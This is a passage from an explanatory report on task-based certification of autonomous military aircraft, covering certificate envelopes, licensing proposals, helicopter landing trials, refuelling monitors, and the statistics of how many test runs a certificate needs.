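The operating envelope has to be wider than the conditions in which the aircraft may land. If the certificate covered only crosswinds of up to 10 knots, the aircraft would not be approved to operate when the wind rose to 12 and it had to abort.

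The scenarios should include ordinary approaches, approaches close to each limit, and surprises such as a person walking onto the deck in the last half mile. The team could run them in simulation, then over an airfield with a deck painted on the runway, and finally at sea. How many runs it needs is a separate statistical question. If the results are good enough, an official can sign a limited certificate. With illustrative figures, it might look like this:

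| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Land on the ship after a mission, or abort and either try again or divert to the airfield |
| Envelope | Daylight. Approaches in crosswinds of up to 20 knots and landings in up to 10. At least 1,020 kg of fuel at the start of every approach. An airfield within reach on 800 kg. The ship holds a steady course during the final approach |
| Human role | The landing officer may order an abort at any time. The remote operator watches the aircraft's crosswind figure and may order a landing. If the two orders conflict, the aircraft aborts |
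| Software | Landing software 4.2 and monitor 1.3, with their data files. Any change suspends the certificate until officials have reviewed it |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A landing on a foul deck or in more than 10 knots of crosswind. An approach that uses more than 220 kg of fuel. A height loss of more than 18 metres after an abort. A crosswind figure that differs from the ship's by more than 2 knots |

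The fuel entry removes a conflict that the earlier methods exposed. An approach uses at most 220 kilograms, so an aircraft that starts with 1,020 always has the 800 it needs to reach the shore, and an abort order can safely take priority. The ship's turn, which the operational model left out, is now outside the envelope. The ship's crew have to warn the aircraft before they change course, but the aircraft is no better at handling a turn. Someone or something has to check every limit in a certificate during the flight.

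Most of the grounds for withdrawing the certificate can arise without an accident. An approach that used 240 kilograms of fuel would break an assumption behind the fuel rule and its proof, even if the landing were perfect. Officials would then suspend or narrow the certificate, for example by raising the minimum fuel.

The Department of Defense warns that realistic scenarios and good measures take time and expertise to develop, and that scoring complex decisions involves some subjectivity. Task-based certification also assumes that a system will gain abilities over time, which some systems never need to do. However, it lets officials withhold approval for tasks where a system is not trusted enough, which the department considers both an ethical and a practical safeguard.

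### Licences for machines

Task-based certification dates back to at least 2016, when Tate, Grier and colleagues proposed it to the Air Force Research Laboratory in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses. They compared it to a driving licence, which permits someone to drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. A driver needs separate licences for a motorcycle and a bus, for example. The licensing authority relies on a mixture of evidence, such as the applicant's age, a training course, a road test and past record, without proving beyond all doubt that the driver is safe.

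Under task-based certification, a military authority would license a system for specified missions, environments and ways of operating. The licence would often cover a team of people and machines. The supporting evidence could include proofs, test results, the system's operating history and the developer's track record. Each part of the case for a licence has an explicit claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two.

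Tate and colleagues describe how a licence might expand in stages for a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes the drone off its path and makes its speed estimates less accurate, which matters most near trees, buildings and poles. The first licence would therefore cover only light wind over flat ground. Later licences could cover either stronger wind or ground with obstacles, but not both together. General approval would come last. The carrier certificate could expand in the same way, first to cover either night landings or 15 knots of crosswind, and only later both together.

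Tate and colleagues propose a "normative oracle" for scoring a system when nobody can list every correct action. It consists of a standard of good behaviour, a way to compare the system's actions with that standard, and a score. The best action doesn't have to be specified in advance. For example, it is hard to choose a good route over rough ground, but easy to see afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. Some of these checks can also run during operations, and a growing mismatch between the standard and the system's decisions could trigger a recall.

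Developers who build a check into a product also need to test that check. The Boeing 787's transponder software was supposed to detect misaligned data packets and recover from them. According to Tate and colleagues, the developers set no standard for the recovery routine and did not monitor it in testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

The study was a proposal, and it acknowledged that testing had not advanced enough to support fielding systems that learn. It also found few concrete methods for combining approvals of separate modules into an approval of the whole system.

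The US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, which tests aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base, adopted the focus on tasks four years later. In *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) argue that testers should judge autonomy for specific tasks over a limited period, never for an entire system. They call the term "fully autonomous" a misnomer and consider arguments about levels of autonomy counterproductive.

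In task-based certification, a task is one or more software services that together achieve a specific objective over a defined period. Several tasks make up a mission. To suppress enemy air defences, for example, a fighter may have to jam a radar, fly in formation, refuel in the air and share airspace with other aircraft. A certificate for formation flying could then count towards several missions, although someone would still have to test the combination of tasks in each one.

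Livermore and Leonard also recommend a "pilot training approach". Air Force testers have traditionally tested only the aircraft and assumed that the pilot is already trained. When software does the pilot's job, they also have to assess the pilot, which instructors and commanding officers used to do. The handbook is intended to give general direction and does not set out a certification procedure.

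### Revising approval as the context changes

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose something similar for both civil and military systems in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022). A dynamic certificate is a list of permitted pairs of use and context, and designers and regulators keep revising the list. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to drug regulation in the United States, where a new medicine may start with limited uses under close supervision and gain broader ones as studies and monitoring support them.

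Testing has three stages. In the laboratory, developers check that the parts work together and build a first model of how the system should behave in each context. In transitional testing, they put the system in difficult, closely controlled situations to find where it fails. In confirmatory testing, people use it in real conditions with gradually less supervision. A system can also move back a stage.

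Their main example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link, and might come down on a delivery robot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone loses its link on 1% of suburban deliveries and 10% of city deliveries, because buildings block the signal. If the robot is underneath 5% of the time, and the two events are independent, the risks per delivery are:

- Suburb: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%
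- City: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

With a limit of 0.1%, a regulator could approve suburban deliveries and refuse city ones. In Bakirtzis and colleagues' model, such probabilities remain variables until tests supply their values. The designer could also make the drone land only on prescribed roofs, where there are no delivery robots, and city deliveries might then become acceptable without a better radio link.

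Unlike licensing, the certification process can change the design and the definition of success as well as the permission. This helps early on, when changes are cheap. It also makes the certificate harder to interpret, because the evidence may come from several versions of the system. The drone's software may change between trials, whereas a medicine's formula stays the same. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that regulators cannot simply copy the procedures for drugs.

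### A pilot's checklist as a specification

Costello, a US Navy test pilot, and Xu, an engineer at the University of Maryland, examined one task in detail, asking what evidence would justify letting software choose an unprepared landing site for a large military helicopter. They interviewed senior officers who qualify aircraft commanders and followed several junior pilots through their training.

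Navy pilots check a landing site with a procedure called SWEEP (size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power). Costello and Xu turned it into a sequence of states for software to follow. The software checks that it has enough fuel, selects a site, applies the SWEEP checks and plans a route in. It repeats the checks during the approach and from the hover to touchdown. If any check fails, it follows its escape route and starts again, and if fuel runs low, it returns to base.

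They gave most of the checks numerical limits for the H-60, a family of helicopters that includes the Black Hawk:

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | A clear circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | 5 degrees forward or back, 2 degrees to either side |
| Obstructions | None that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | 2 to 20 knots of headwind and less than 5 knots of crosswind |
| Power | 10% more than the approach and landing need |
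| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Route in | A valid one exists |
| Escape route | A valid one exists |

Eight yes-or-no answers give 256 (2<sup>8</sup>) possible results, and the software may land the helicopter only when all eight are "yes". Within those limits, the software can still choose freely. On an empty football field in calm weather, officials could not predict where the helicopter would land, but they would know it would be between the 15-yard lines, clear of the goalposts.

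Costello and Xu also wrote the rules in a theorem prover and applied them to 11 hypothetical sites. One site met all ten conditions in the model. The other ten sites each failed one condition, and the model rejected them. Costello and Xu showed the work to four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots. All four agreed that the checks would be enough to qualify the software for this task if the assumptions were valid.

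The prover confirms that the software would refuse a site with a dangerous obstruction, but only if something has already recognised the obstruction as dangerous. Costello and Xu acknowledge that their assumptions still contain judgement calls and that their analysis is not a formal verification of the software. They offered the analysis as one piece of evidence for officials to consider, and submitted it for the next revision of the Navy's airworthiness process.

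### Seventy-nine landings and no clearance

*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, tested the weak assumption against data from 21 flights of a UH-1 helicopter that used a laser scanner and software from Aurora Flight Sciences to choose where to land. A safety pilot was on board throughout. The Office of Naval Research had paid for the flights as a demonstration, and nobody had applied for a certificate. Costello and colleagues later analysed the data as if it came from a developmental test followed by an operational test.

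The six developmental flights took place at a Marine Corps base in Virginia, under conditions the test team controlled. The software had to find a large enough site with a slope of less than 3 degrees and avoid obstacles the size of an 18-inch equipment case. During some approaches, the team drove a golf cart into the landing area to see whether the helicopter would abort. To pass, Costello and colleagues required 25 landings without the safety pilot having to stop any approach for breaking the requirements. The helicopter passed with 33 landings.

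Problems had already appeared. The software stopped looking once it found an acceptable site, even if a better one was nearby. It chose one site too close to a road and another too close to people. On one flight, the safety pilot took over to land nearer senior officers waiting to see the helicopter.

For the operational test, the helicopter flew 15 times during a Marine exercise in the California desert, and the Marines chose the locations. Costello and colleagues count 46 landings, although their flight-by-flight table adds up to 47. The helicopter completed one landing in a full brownout, when dust from the rotor hides the ground from the crew.

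The software did worse with ordinary objects. At a dirt runway, Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land. The software classified the sandbags as obstacles and picked another spot. On a flight to deliver water, it had difficulty finding a landing site among the bushes, so the safety pilot landed by hand. It treated any object 11 inches high as a hazard, including shrubs and tumbleweeds that the downdraught would have blown away.

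Senior naval officers who qualify pilots reviewed the results and agreed unanimously that the system had not shown it could make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Costello and colleagues concluded that it was neither effective nor suitable for the task, and that the Navy would not have granted a clearance. One of them was an Aurora test pilot, which makes the negative verdict more convincing. They also judged that none of the software's decisions would have been unsafe.

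The number of landings is a poor measure of competence because it leaves out the sites the software refused. On the first desert flight, the software accepted only two of the four sites it examined. A better measure would be the software's acceptance rate for sites that a qualified pilot would use.

Some refusals came from the contract, which required 20 metres between the landing point and any obstacle. The rotor reaches about 7.4 metres, so the clear circle had to cover more than seven times the area the rotor sweeps. A smaller margin would have allowed more sites, but the software would still have been unable to interpret sandbags.

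The helicopter is the clearest real case of a system that met its requirements and was still unfit. The Virginia results might have supported a certificate that Costello and colleagues did not put to the officers, for landings on open, cleared ground with nobody marking a spot and a person confirming the site. A commander might not find that useful enough to pay for, but it is the kind of limited first licence that Tate and colleagues had in mind.

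### Refuelling as the first behaviour to certify

After the landing studies, Costello and Xu proposed in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation* that the Navy start with aerial refuelling. They expected officials to hesitate over an aircraft that flies itself from take-off to landing. Refuelling is a single, well-defined task, and certifying it would help officials get used to autonomy.

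A Navy tanker trails a hose that ends in a basket called a drogue. The receiving aircraft has to push its probe into a coupler at the centre of the drogue with less than 4 inches of error. Turbulence and the air pushed ahead of the receiving aircraft move the drogue. Costello and Xu propose using a camera and a neural network to find the drogue, and a runtime assurance monitor to keep the aircraft inside two zones.

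The "corridor of autonomy" is an imaginary cylinder 10 feet across and 20 feet long, centred on the place where the drogue should be, 42 feet behind the refuelling pod and 5 feet below it. If the network identifies something outside the corridor as a drogue, such as one of the tanker's exhaust nozzles, the aircraft ignores it. The "cone of happiness" starts at the 8-inch coupler and widens towards the receiver. If the probe leaves the cone, the aircraft slows down and returns to a waiting position 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue.

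Officials would then approve limits on the aircraft's behaviour, because they cannot test everything it might do. The corridor is a good basis for this because the monitor can calculate it from satellite navigation without using the network. The cone is a weaker basis because it depends on the camera system's estimate of the drogue's position. If the network estimates that the drogue is 2 feet to the left of its true position, the cone shifts too, and the probe can stay inside it but miss the coupler.

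Costello and Xu present no flight data and leave the cone's dimensions to future tests. They also list cases that officials would have to resolve, including emergencies, hardware faults, sensor limitations and cyberattacks. Uncrewed aircraft had already refuelled in demonstrations, by NASA and DARPA in 2006 and with the Navy's X-47B in 2015. Both demonstrations had interim clearances with many precautions and human supervision. The aim was a permanent clearance for routine use.

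Government, industry and university specialists had discussed the same case at a two-day online summit in June 2021. Participants included the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman (Costello and Adams, 2023, *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*). They discussed a generic aircraft so that competing companies could speak openly.

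The participants agreed on a certification framework that combined the corridor with a keep-out zone around the tanker and a predictable monitor to enforce both. The keep-out zone partly makes up for the cone's weakness, because a misplaced drogue should then cause a missed connection rather than a collision. A national working group on airworthiness and AI endorsed the results.

The summit did not certify an aircraft. The government still had to write criteria and standards for AI and decide how developers could show that they met them. Costello and Adams recommend confining machine learning to development until there is confidence in it. They also suggest human supervision as an extra safeguard, although participants at the summit had assumed that nobody would supervise the aircraft.

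### Has anyone approved a fielded system this way?

The Department of Defense says task-based certification is gaining prominence, but its section on the method names no system certified this way. The only further reading it lists is a 2014 paper on requirements for information systems. The studies by Costello and his co-authors describe no fielded example either.

The Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, shows how the older approach works. Costello and Xu explain that the Navy cleared it to fly without a pilot, but an operator on the ground remains responsible. If it loses its radio link, it flies to a point the operator chose beforehand and lands there without evaluating the site.

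Task certificates would suit the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft well. A squadron could use one of these uncrewed jets, which are meant to fly with crewed fighters, for formation flying before anyone approved it to jam a radar. Whether these aircraft had such certificates by late 2026 is unconfirmed, because none of the works above reports one and the Air Force might not publish them.

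Civil regulators could use the same approach. Suppose a regulator has approved driverless taxis for city streets and freeways, and several of them drive into a closed construction zone on a freeway. With a dynamic certificate, the regulator could bar the taxis from freeways and let them keep working in the city.

The regulator might do so even if the taxis had a strong overall safety record, because an average over millions of miles can hide poor performance in a rare situation.

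Such a ban might not contain the problem, however, because city streets also have construction sites. It would work if the software misread the closure because of freeway speeds or layouts. But if the software cannot interpret cones and barriers, it could make the same mistake in a city, though probably at lower speed. A regulator has to know why a system failed before deciding how much of its approval to withdraw.

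### What a task leaves out

One objection to task-based certification is that tasks have clearer boundaries on paper than in the field, as in the sandbag example. Costello and colleagues evaluated only the landing in a resupply mission, but the right place to land depended on where the Marines wanted their supplies, where the fuel was and sometimes who was watching. A pilot picks up this information without treating it as a separate task. Certifiers can widen the task to include it, but if they keep doing so, they end up trying to certify the whole mission.

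A narrower certificate can also leave those decisions to a person. On the carrier, the landing officer already judges whether the deck is safe and can order an abort. Relying on the officer makes the task easier to certify, but only if the officer is present and has time to act.

Another objection is that tests for people rely on human common sense. A driving examiner does not check whether the applicant can tell a plastic bag from a rock, because nearly every applicant can. A machine that passes the same test may lack abilities that the test never measured, so certifiers have to add trials that would be pointless for a person, and they will not think of every trial they need.

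A system can also perform a task well while relying on a flawed method. The faulty carrier aircraft from the STPA example, which estimated the crosswind from its sideslip at altitude, could be certified if the wind happened to be the same at every height during the trials.

Testers can look for this by separating conditions that usually occur together, such as strong wind at altitude and strong wind at the deck, and by recording the figures behind each decision. Bakirtzis and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a system works as its designers intended but its users define success differently. They expect many such mismatches to appear only when untrained people start using the system, so they want close supervision at that stage. The carrier certificate provides a similar check, because officials can withdraw it when the aircraft's crosswind figure differs from the ship's by more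 than 2 knots, even if every landing so far has been good.

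## How much testing does a task certificate need?

The amount of testing depends on how often the system has to succeed and how confident officials want to be. For the carrier landing, each approach is one trial, which succeeds if the aircraft lands when it should or aborts when it should. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of approaches succeed, the aircraft has to make 299 successful approaches in a row. Few programmes can fly that many approaches to a ship, so testers try to learn more from each flight and get some of the evidence elsewhere.

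### Counting failure-free trials

If an aircraft succeeds on each approach with probability p, and no approach affects the next, it succeeds on all n approaches with probability p<sup>n</sup>. An aircraft that is not good enough could still have a perfect record by luck. Testers therefore make n large enough that an aircraft with a success rate of p or lower would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

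p<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

| Success rate to show | Trials with no failures | Trials if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate officials will accept, so a rate one-tenth as high requires ten times as many trials.

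*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that "95% confidence" means software worse than the required level has no more than a 5% chance of passing every trial. This is different from a 95% chance that this particular aircraft is good enough. To calculate that chance, an assessor needs a starting estimate of how good the aircraft is (a "prior"), which is then updated with the trial results.

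The same result can also support several claims. JPL, NASA's laboratory for robotic spaceflight, gives the example of five passes out of five, which support many different pairs of reliability and confidence. For the aircraft, 29 approaches without a failure support a success rate of 90% with 95% confidence, or 95% with 77% confidence. A certificate that gives the success rate without the confidence is incomplete.

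Good aircraft can easily fail these tests. One that succeeds on 99.5% of approaches has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 299 without a failure. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test design, criticises a popular rule for planning reliability tests because it does not account for the risk of rejecting an acceptable system. A longer test that allows a few failures reduces this risk but requires more flying.

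### Where autonomy strains the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao explain why failures often cluster. Bad weather can keep a system in conditions that make it fail, and a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state. Fifty approaches on one calm afternoon may therefore count as far fewer than fifty independent trials.

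Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers: x, the overall probability of failure, and λ, the probability that the trial after a failure also fails. The probability of n successes in a row is then

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]<sup>n−1</sup>

Suppose an aircraft fails on 1% of approaches. If its failures are independent, λ equals x, and the aircraft has a 5% chance of completing 299 approaches without a failure. If λ is 0.9, that chance rises to 73%, and testers would need 2,956 approaches to bring it down to 5%. Spreading the approaches over many days and restarting the software between them should help make failures less dependent on each other.

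Further testing can be pointless if an assessor doubts that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence that the assessor's evidence can justify. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long failure-free record eventually lowers it further, because unreliable software whose failures cluster could also produce such a record.

The formula also assumes that the trials have the same mix of conditions as real operations. Suppose the aircraft succeeds on 99.9% of approaches in calm seas and 90% in rough ones. If 5% of approaches are in rough seas, its overall success rate is 99.4%. If the ship moves to an ocean where 40% of approaches are in rough seas, the rate falls to 96%, even though the aircraft is the same.

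For simple automation, testers can often estimate the mix of conditions. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that testers probably cannot do this for advanced autonomy, even when there is no enemy. The relevant conditions include the machine's memory, its internal picture of the world and its training data, and nobody knows how often each combination will arise.

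The third assumption is that the software stays the same throughout the trials. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team testing AI pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16, made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. That pace suits research, but those flights can't count as 21 trials of one system.

### Combining tasks into a mission

If a mission consists of ten independent certified tasks, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90.4%, so the mission would fail about once in ten attempts.

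This figure can be too low if the tasks share a cause of failure. If a single navigation fault caused every failure in all ten tasks, the failures would all happen on the same missions, and 99% of missions would succeed.

The estimate can also be too high, usually because one task leaves the system in a worse state than the next task's testers assumed. Suppose the aircraft lands correctly 99% of the time in trials that start with plenty of fuel. In a real mission, it returns with less after a slow refuelling or a long search, and its landing success rate drops to 90%. If the other nine tasks stay at 99%, the mission succeeds only 82% of the time.

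Testing each task separately is more efficient than it looks if the tasks are independent. If each of the ten tasks passes 299 trials without a failure, the results support a success rate of 99% for the whole mission, not just the 90% or so that testers would get by multiplying ten lower limits of 99%. This is because the chance of ten perfect records is the mission's success rate raised to the power of 299, which is less than 5% if that rate is below 99%. Testers still need to run some complete missions to check for dependence, because separate trials cannot reveal it.

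### Choosing which conditions to fly

A designed experiment varies several conditions at once across a planned set of runs, so that each run provides information about all of them. The Department of Defense says its regulations require programmes to use such statistical methods.

Suppose the carrier team wants to extend its daylight certificate to dusk and night. It chooses three crosswinds, three sea states and three kinds of lighting, which make 27 combinations. It can start with these nine:

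| Crosswind | Calm sea | Moderate sea | Rough sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 knots | Day | Dusk | Night |
| 6 knots | Dusk | Night | Day |
| 10 knots | Night | Day | Dusk |

The team tests each crosswind speed once with every sea state and once with every kind of lighting. It measures how far the aircraft touches down from its aim point, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. If the average miss is 2 metres at 2 knots, 3 metres at 6 knots and 7 metres at 10 knots, the difference probably comes from the wind, because all three averages include the same seas and lighting. The team can then use its next runs to test strong winds.

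The saving depends on each condition having a separate effect. If wind and darkness are harmful only in combination, the nine runs could lead the team to blame the sea state by mistake. The nine runs also leave out the worst case, a 10-knot crosswind over a rough sea at night, which the team should add. The team can't control the weather at sea, so it may have to wait for some of the combinations or simulate them.

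Nine runs can show which conditions matter, but not that the aircraft is reliable. Even nine successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 72%.

In simulation, a program can use the results so far to choose the next run. The landing software should switch from landing to aborting at 10 knots of crosswind. To find where it does switch, a tester can try 0 and 20 knots, then 10, and keep halving the interval in which the decision changes. This finds the switch to within a tenth of a knot in ten runs, whereas trying every tenth of a knot from 0 to 20 would take 201. If the software switches at 7 knots in rough seas, the team knows to fly approaches in those conditions.

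When several conditions vary, the program fits an approximate model to the results and picks the next run where the output seems to change fastest or is hardest to predict. The Department of Defense lists the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, BEAST and MARGInS as tools for such searches. Sparrow and colleagues consider efficient search a key part of testing autonomy, but warn that it may not be enough. Halving an interval, for example, finds one boundary but can miss a small pocket of failures elsewhere.

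Testers should not use these runs to calculate a success rate. The program was searching for failures, so the proportion of runs that fail does not measure how often the aircraft would fail in service.

### Simulators and stand-in aircraft

A simulator can run the 2,995 approaches that are impractical to fly. The Department of Defense warns that some decision software works properly only at normal speed, in which case one computer would need about three weeks at ten minutes per approach. Even if every approach succeeds, the 95% confidence applies only to the simulated aircraft over a simulated sea. To find out whether it also applies to the real aircraft, testers have to fly some of the same approaches and compare the results.

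The department advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the hook must touch down within 9 metres of the aim point, and the average landing is on target in both the simulator and the flights. The standard deviation is 3 metres in the simulator but 6 metres in flight. If the errors are normally distributed, the simulator predicts that 0.3% of landings will miss the zone, but the real figure is about 13%.

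The team that tested the X-47B, the uncrewed jet on which the carrier example is loosely modelled, made this kind of comparison with data from the aircraft's second flight. *Lessons Learned During Developmental Test of the X-47B Aircraft* (Loustaunau and Everson, 2012) plots measurements from that flight, including rates of pitch, roll and yaw, against the simulator's predictions, and the lines match very closely. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduced the aircraft's motion in those manoeuvres, but it would not show whether a simulator also reproduced the wind behind a ship or a camera's view of a wet deck.

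Testers can also mix real and simulated parts in one trial, which the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing. For example, the real aircraft could approach a marked runway while a computer supplies the ship's motion. When a simulated sailor walks onto the simulated deck, a real landing officer at a simulator orders an abort. The engine, data link and officer's reaction are real, but nobody is in danger. The Pentagon recommends starting with mostly simulated parts and adding real ones as the system matures.

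A surrogate aircraft carries the new software in place of the aircraft it was written for, usually with a pilot on board. Before the X-47B went to sea, the Navy put its avionics and software into a crewed F/A-18D fighter, which landed on the carrier Eisenhower in July 2011. *Navy UCAS achieves milestone aboard Eisenhower*, from the Navy's aircraft development command (NAVAIR), explains that a King Air, a cheaper, small propeller aircraft, tested every function that did not require touching the deck.

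One of the team's lessons was that "surrogates are not exactly like the test article". According to Loustaunau and Everson, the surrogates responded to the software's commands differently from the simulation. The software also gave unexpected guidance when the aircraft was not exactly on its path as automatic control took over.

Surrogates can still save a lot of money. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, describe a system that decides by itself when to destroy a missile that has strayed off course. In September 2025 they tested it on a crewed NASA aircraft, which deliberately crossed virtual boundaries. The system gave the termination command each time it should have, and the flight cost less than half as much as similar traditional tests. The aircraft supplied the same data streams as a missile, but it could not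 match a missile's speed or acceleration.

The X-62A is the most advanced surrogate for fighter software. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the program's AI pilots went from simulated dogfights to flying the real aircraft in less than three years. But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the usual sequence of simulation, tests with real hardware and then flight is slow. It adds that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries, so success on it leaves those parts of a combat task untested.

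### What the X-47B trials could show

The X-47B programme used nearly all of these methods. NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline* describes thousands of simulated landings, more than 160 precision approaches ashore and 16 approaches to a carrier by July 2013. Five of the 16 were planned tests of the abort ("wave-off") functions, nine were touch-and-go landings, and two ended with the hook catching a wire. NAVAIR's *Navy X-47B Unmanned Combat Air System completes carrier tests* (2013) reports 26 more touchdowns and seven more wave-offs that November, in stronger winds from different directions.

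The formula gives the highest success rate that each set of approaches could support, assuming none of them failed:

| Approaches | Number | Success rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ashore | 160 | 98% |
| At sea, up to July 2013 | 16 | 83% |
| At sea, November 2013 | 33 | 91% |

The aircraft's true success rate may have been much higher than these figures, which are only what this number of approaches can prove. Combining all three rows would support a rate of almost 99%, but only if landing on a runway were as hard as landing on a ship. The abort decision has the least evidence. In November the aircraft made only two of its seven wave-offs autonomously, and the ship commanded the rest. Two correct decisions out of two support a success rate of 22%.

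The Navy wanted to demonstrate that an uncrewed jet could work with a carrier, not to prove a success rate. Budget cuts and the ship's other duties also ruled out more tests at that stage. "In the end we counted our available test time in minutes," said the programme manager, Jaime Engdahl. Risk also limited testing. Loustaunau and Everson's team first wanted 19 high-speed taxi runs, reduced them to 11, and settled for four after the brakes pulled unevenly.

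Small samples are still normal. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on a week of X-62A flights with software that stops a pilot from breaking safety limits. The software completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Fourteen successes at a single task would support a success rate of only 81%, so the case for such software has to rest mainly on its mathematics and on how well the flights covered the difficult conditions.

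### Using pilots as the standard

If people already do the task, officials can ask whether the machine does it at least as well. Suppose Navy pilots make the right decision on 95 of 100 approaches. The aircraft would need 59 failure-free approaches to show a success rate of 95%. But 100 approaches is a small sample, so the pilots' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. To show that it matches the top of that range, the aircraft would need 149 failure-free approaches. For a fair comparison, the pilots must also have flown in the same conditions and been scored by the same rules.

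Some tasks have no such baseline, and the Department of Defense warns that some human standards need an expert to interpret them.

Test pilots have long used rating scales to turn their judgement into numbers. On the best known, the Cooper-Harper scale, a pilot answers yes-or-no questions to reach a score from 1 to 10 for how easily an aircraft can be controlled. It measures how hard the pilot has to work, so it does not suit an aircraft that flies itself. In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), the former test pilot Robert Joslin proposes a scale that rates what a human had to do when the automation got something wrong.

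| Rating | Situation when the pilot stepped in | What the pilot prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Normal procedures still worked | Inconvenience |
| 3 or 4 | Normal procedures no longer worked, but nobody was in danger | Minor damage or injury |
| 5 or 6 | The aircraft or people were in danger | Major damage, serious injury or death |

The lower number in each pair means the pilot followed an existing procedure, and the higher number means the pilot had to improvise. If the carrier aircraft continued towards a foul deck and the landing officer ordered a standard abort, the rating would be 5. A plain count of interventions would not distinguish this from a safety pilot taking over to park closer to some visitors, as happened in the Navy's helicopter trials.

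Joslin also wants testers to check whether each intervention was justified. For example, the landing officer may have ordered an abort a second before the aircraft would have aborted by itself. Testers could rerun the approach in a simulator without the order, though the result would depend on the simulator. Joslin's scale is still a proposal, and it works only if somebody is supervising the aircraft closely enough to intervene.

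A new landing program needs a much longer test than a new pilot does. Even if a Navy helicopter pilot succeeded in all 17 training events for unprepared sites, those successes alone would support a success rate of only 84%. The commanding officer can trust the pilot with so little evidence because the Navy has trained thousands of similar people and knows how those who passed went on to perform. No such record exists for a new landing program, so its own trials have to provide far more of the evidence.

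Approving software by mistake also has wider consequences than approving a pilot by mistake, because a pilot's weakness puts only one aircraft at risk at a time. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If 50 aircraft share the fault in estimating crosswind, they could all reject the same safe deck.

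### After a software update

Changing the landing software suspends the carrier certificate, but the team can keep some of its earlier work. Its measurements of the ship's motion and the airflow behind the ship are still valid. So is its figure of 18 metres for height lost in an abort, unless the update affects the engine or flight controls. The team also has its test scenarios and a simulator that it has compared with real flights.

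When the software changes, the team cannot simply carry over the count of successful approaches. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that trials support a claim about the software's reliability only if they use the same version. Statistical models can sometimes predict a new version's failure rate from the trend across earlier ones, but this is probably infeasible for machine-learned components because nobody can explain how the change affects their behaviour. For example, retraining a network to recognise sandbags could make it worse at recognising people.

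A sensible first step is to replay recorded approaches through both versions and look for different decisions. If the decisions differ on 40 out of 10,000 approaches, experts can review those 40. Replay works only up to the first difference, because after that the aircraft would no longer have followed the recorded path. The team needs a simulator to follow what happens next, and then new flights in the affected conditions. NAVAIR (2012) reports that the X-47B team used surrogate flights in this way that year to judge a new version of the software. Loustaunau and Everson warn that rechecking the software after each fix took longer than expected.

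A separate safety system can make updates much quicker. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says that testers on the X-62A can change an AI pilot and fly it again within hours, because the aircraft has an independent system that disconnects the software if it exceeds safety limits. As long as that system stays the same, the evidence for it carries over to the new AI pilot. This evidence supports the claim that the new pilot is safe to test, but not that it performs the task well.

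More of the old evidence can count when the surroundings change but the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 2026) study a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and now has to drive in summer. They assume an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, then calculate the lowest confidence the evidence can justify. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

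The benefit also levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios, but more winter driving would add little. The method relies on the new conditions being no worse than those already tested, so it could help certify the carrier aircraft for calmer waters, but not extend a daytime certificate to night. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

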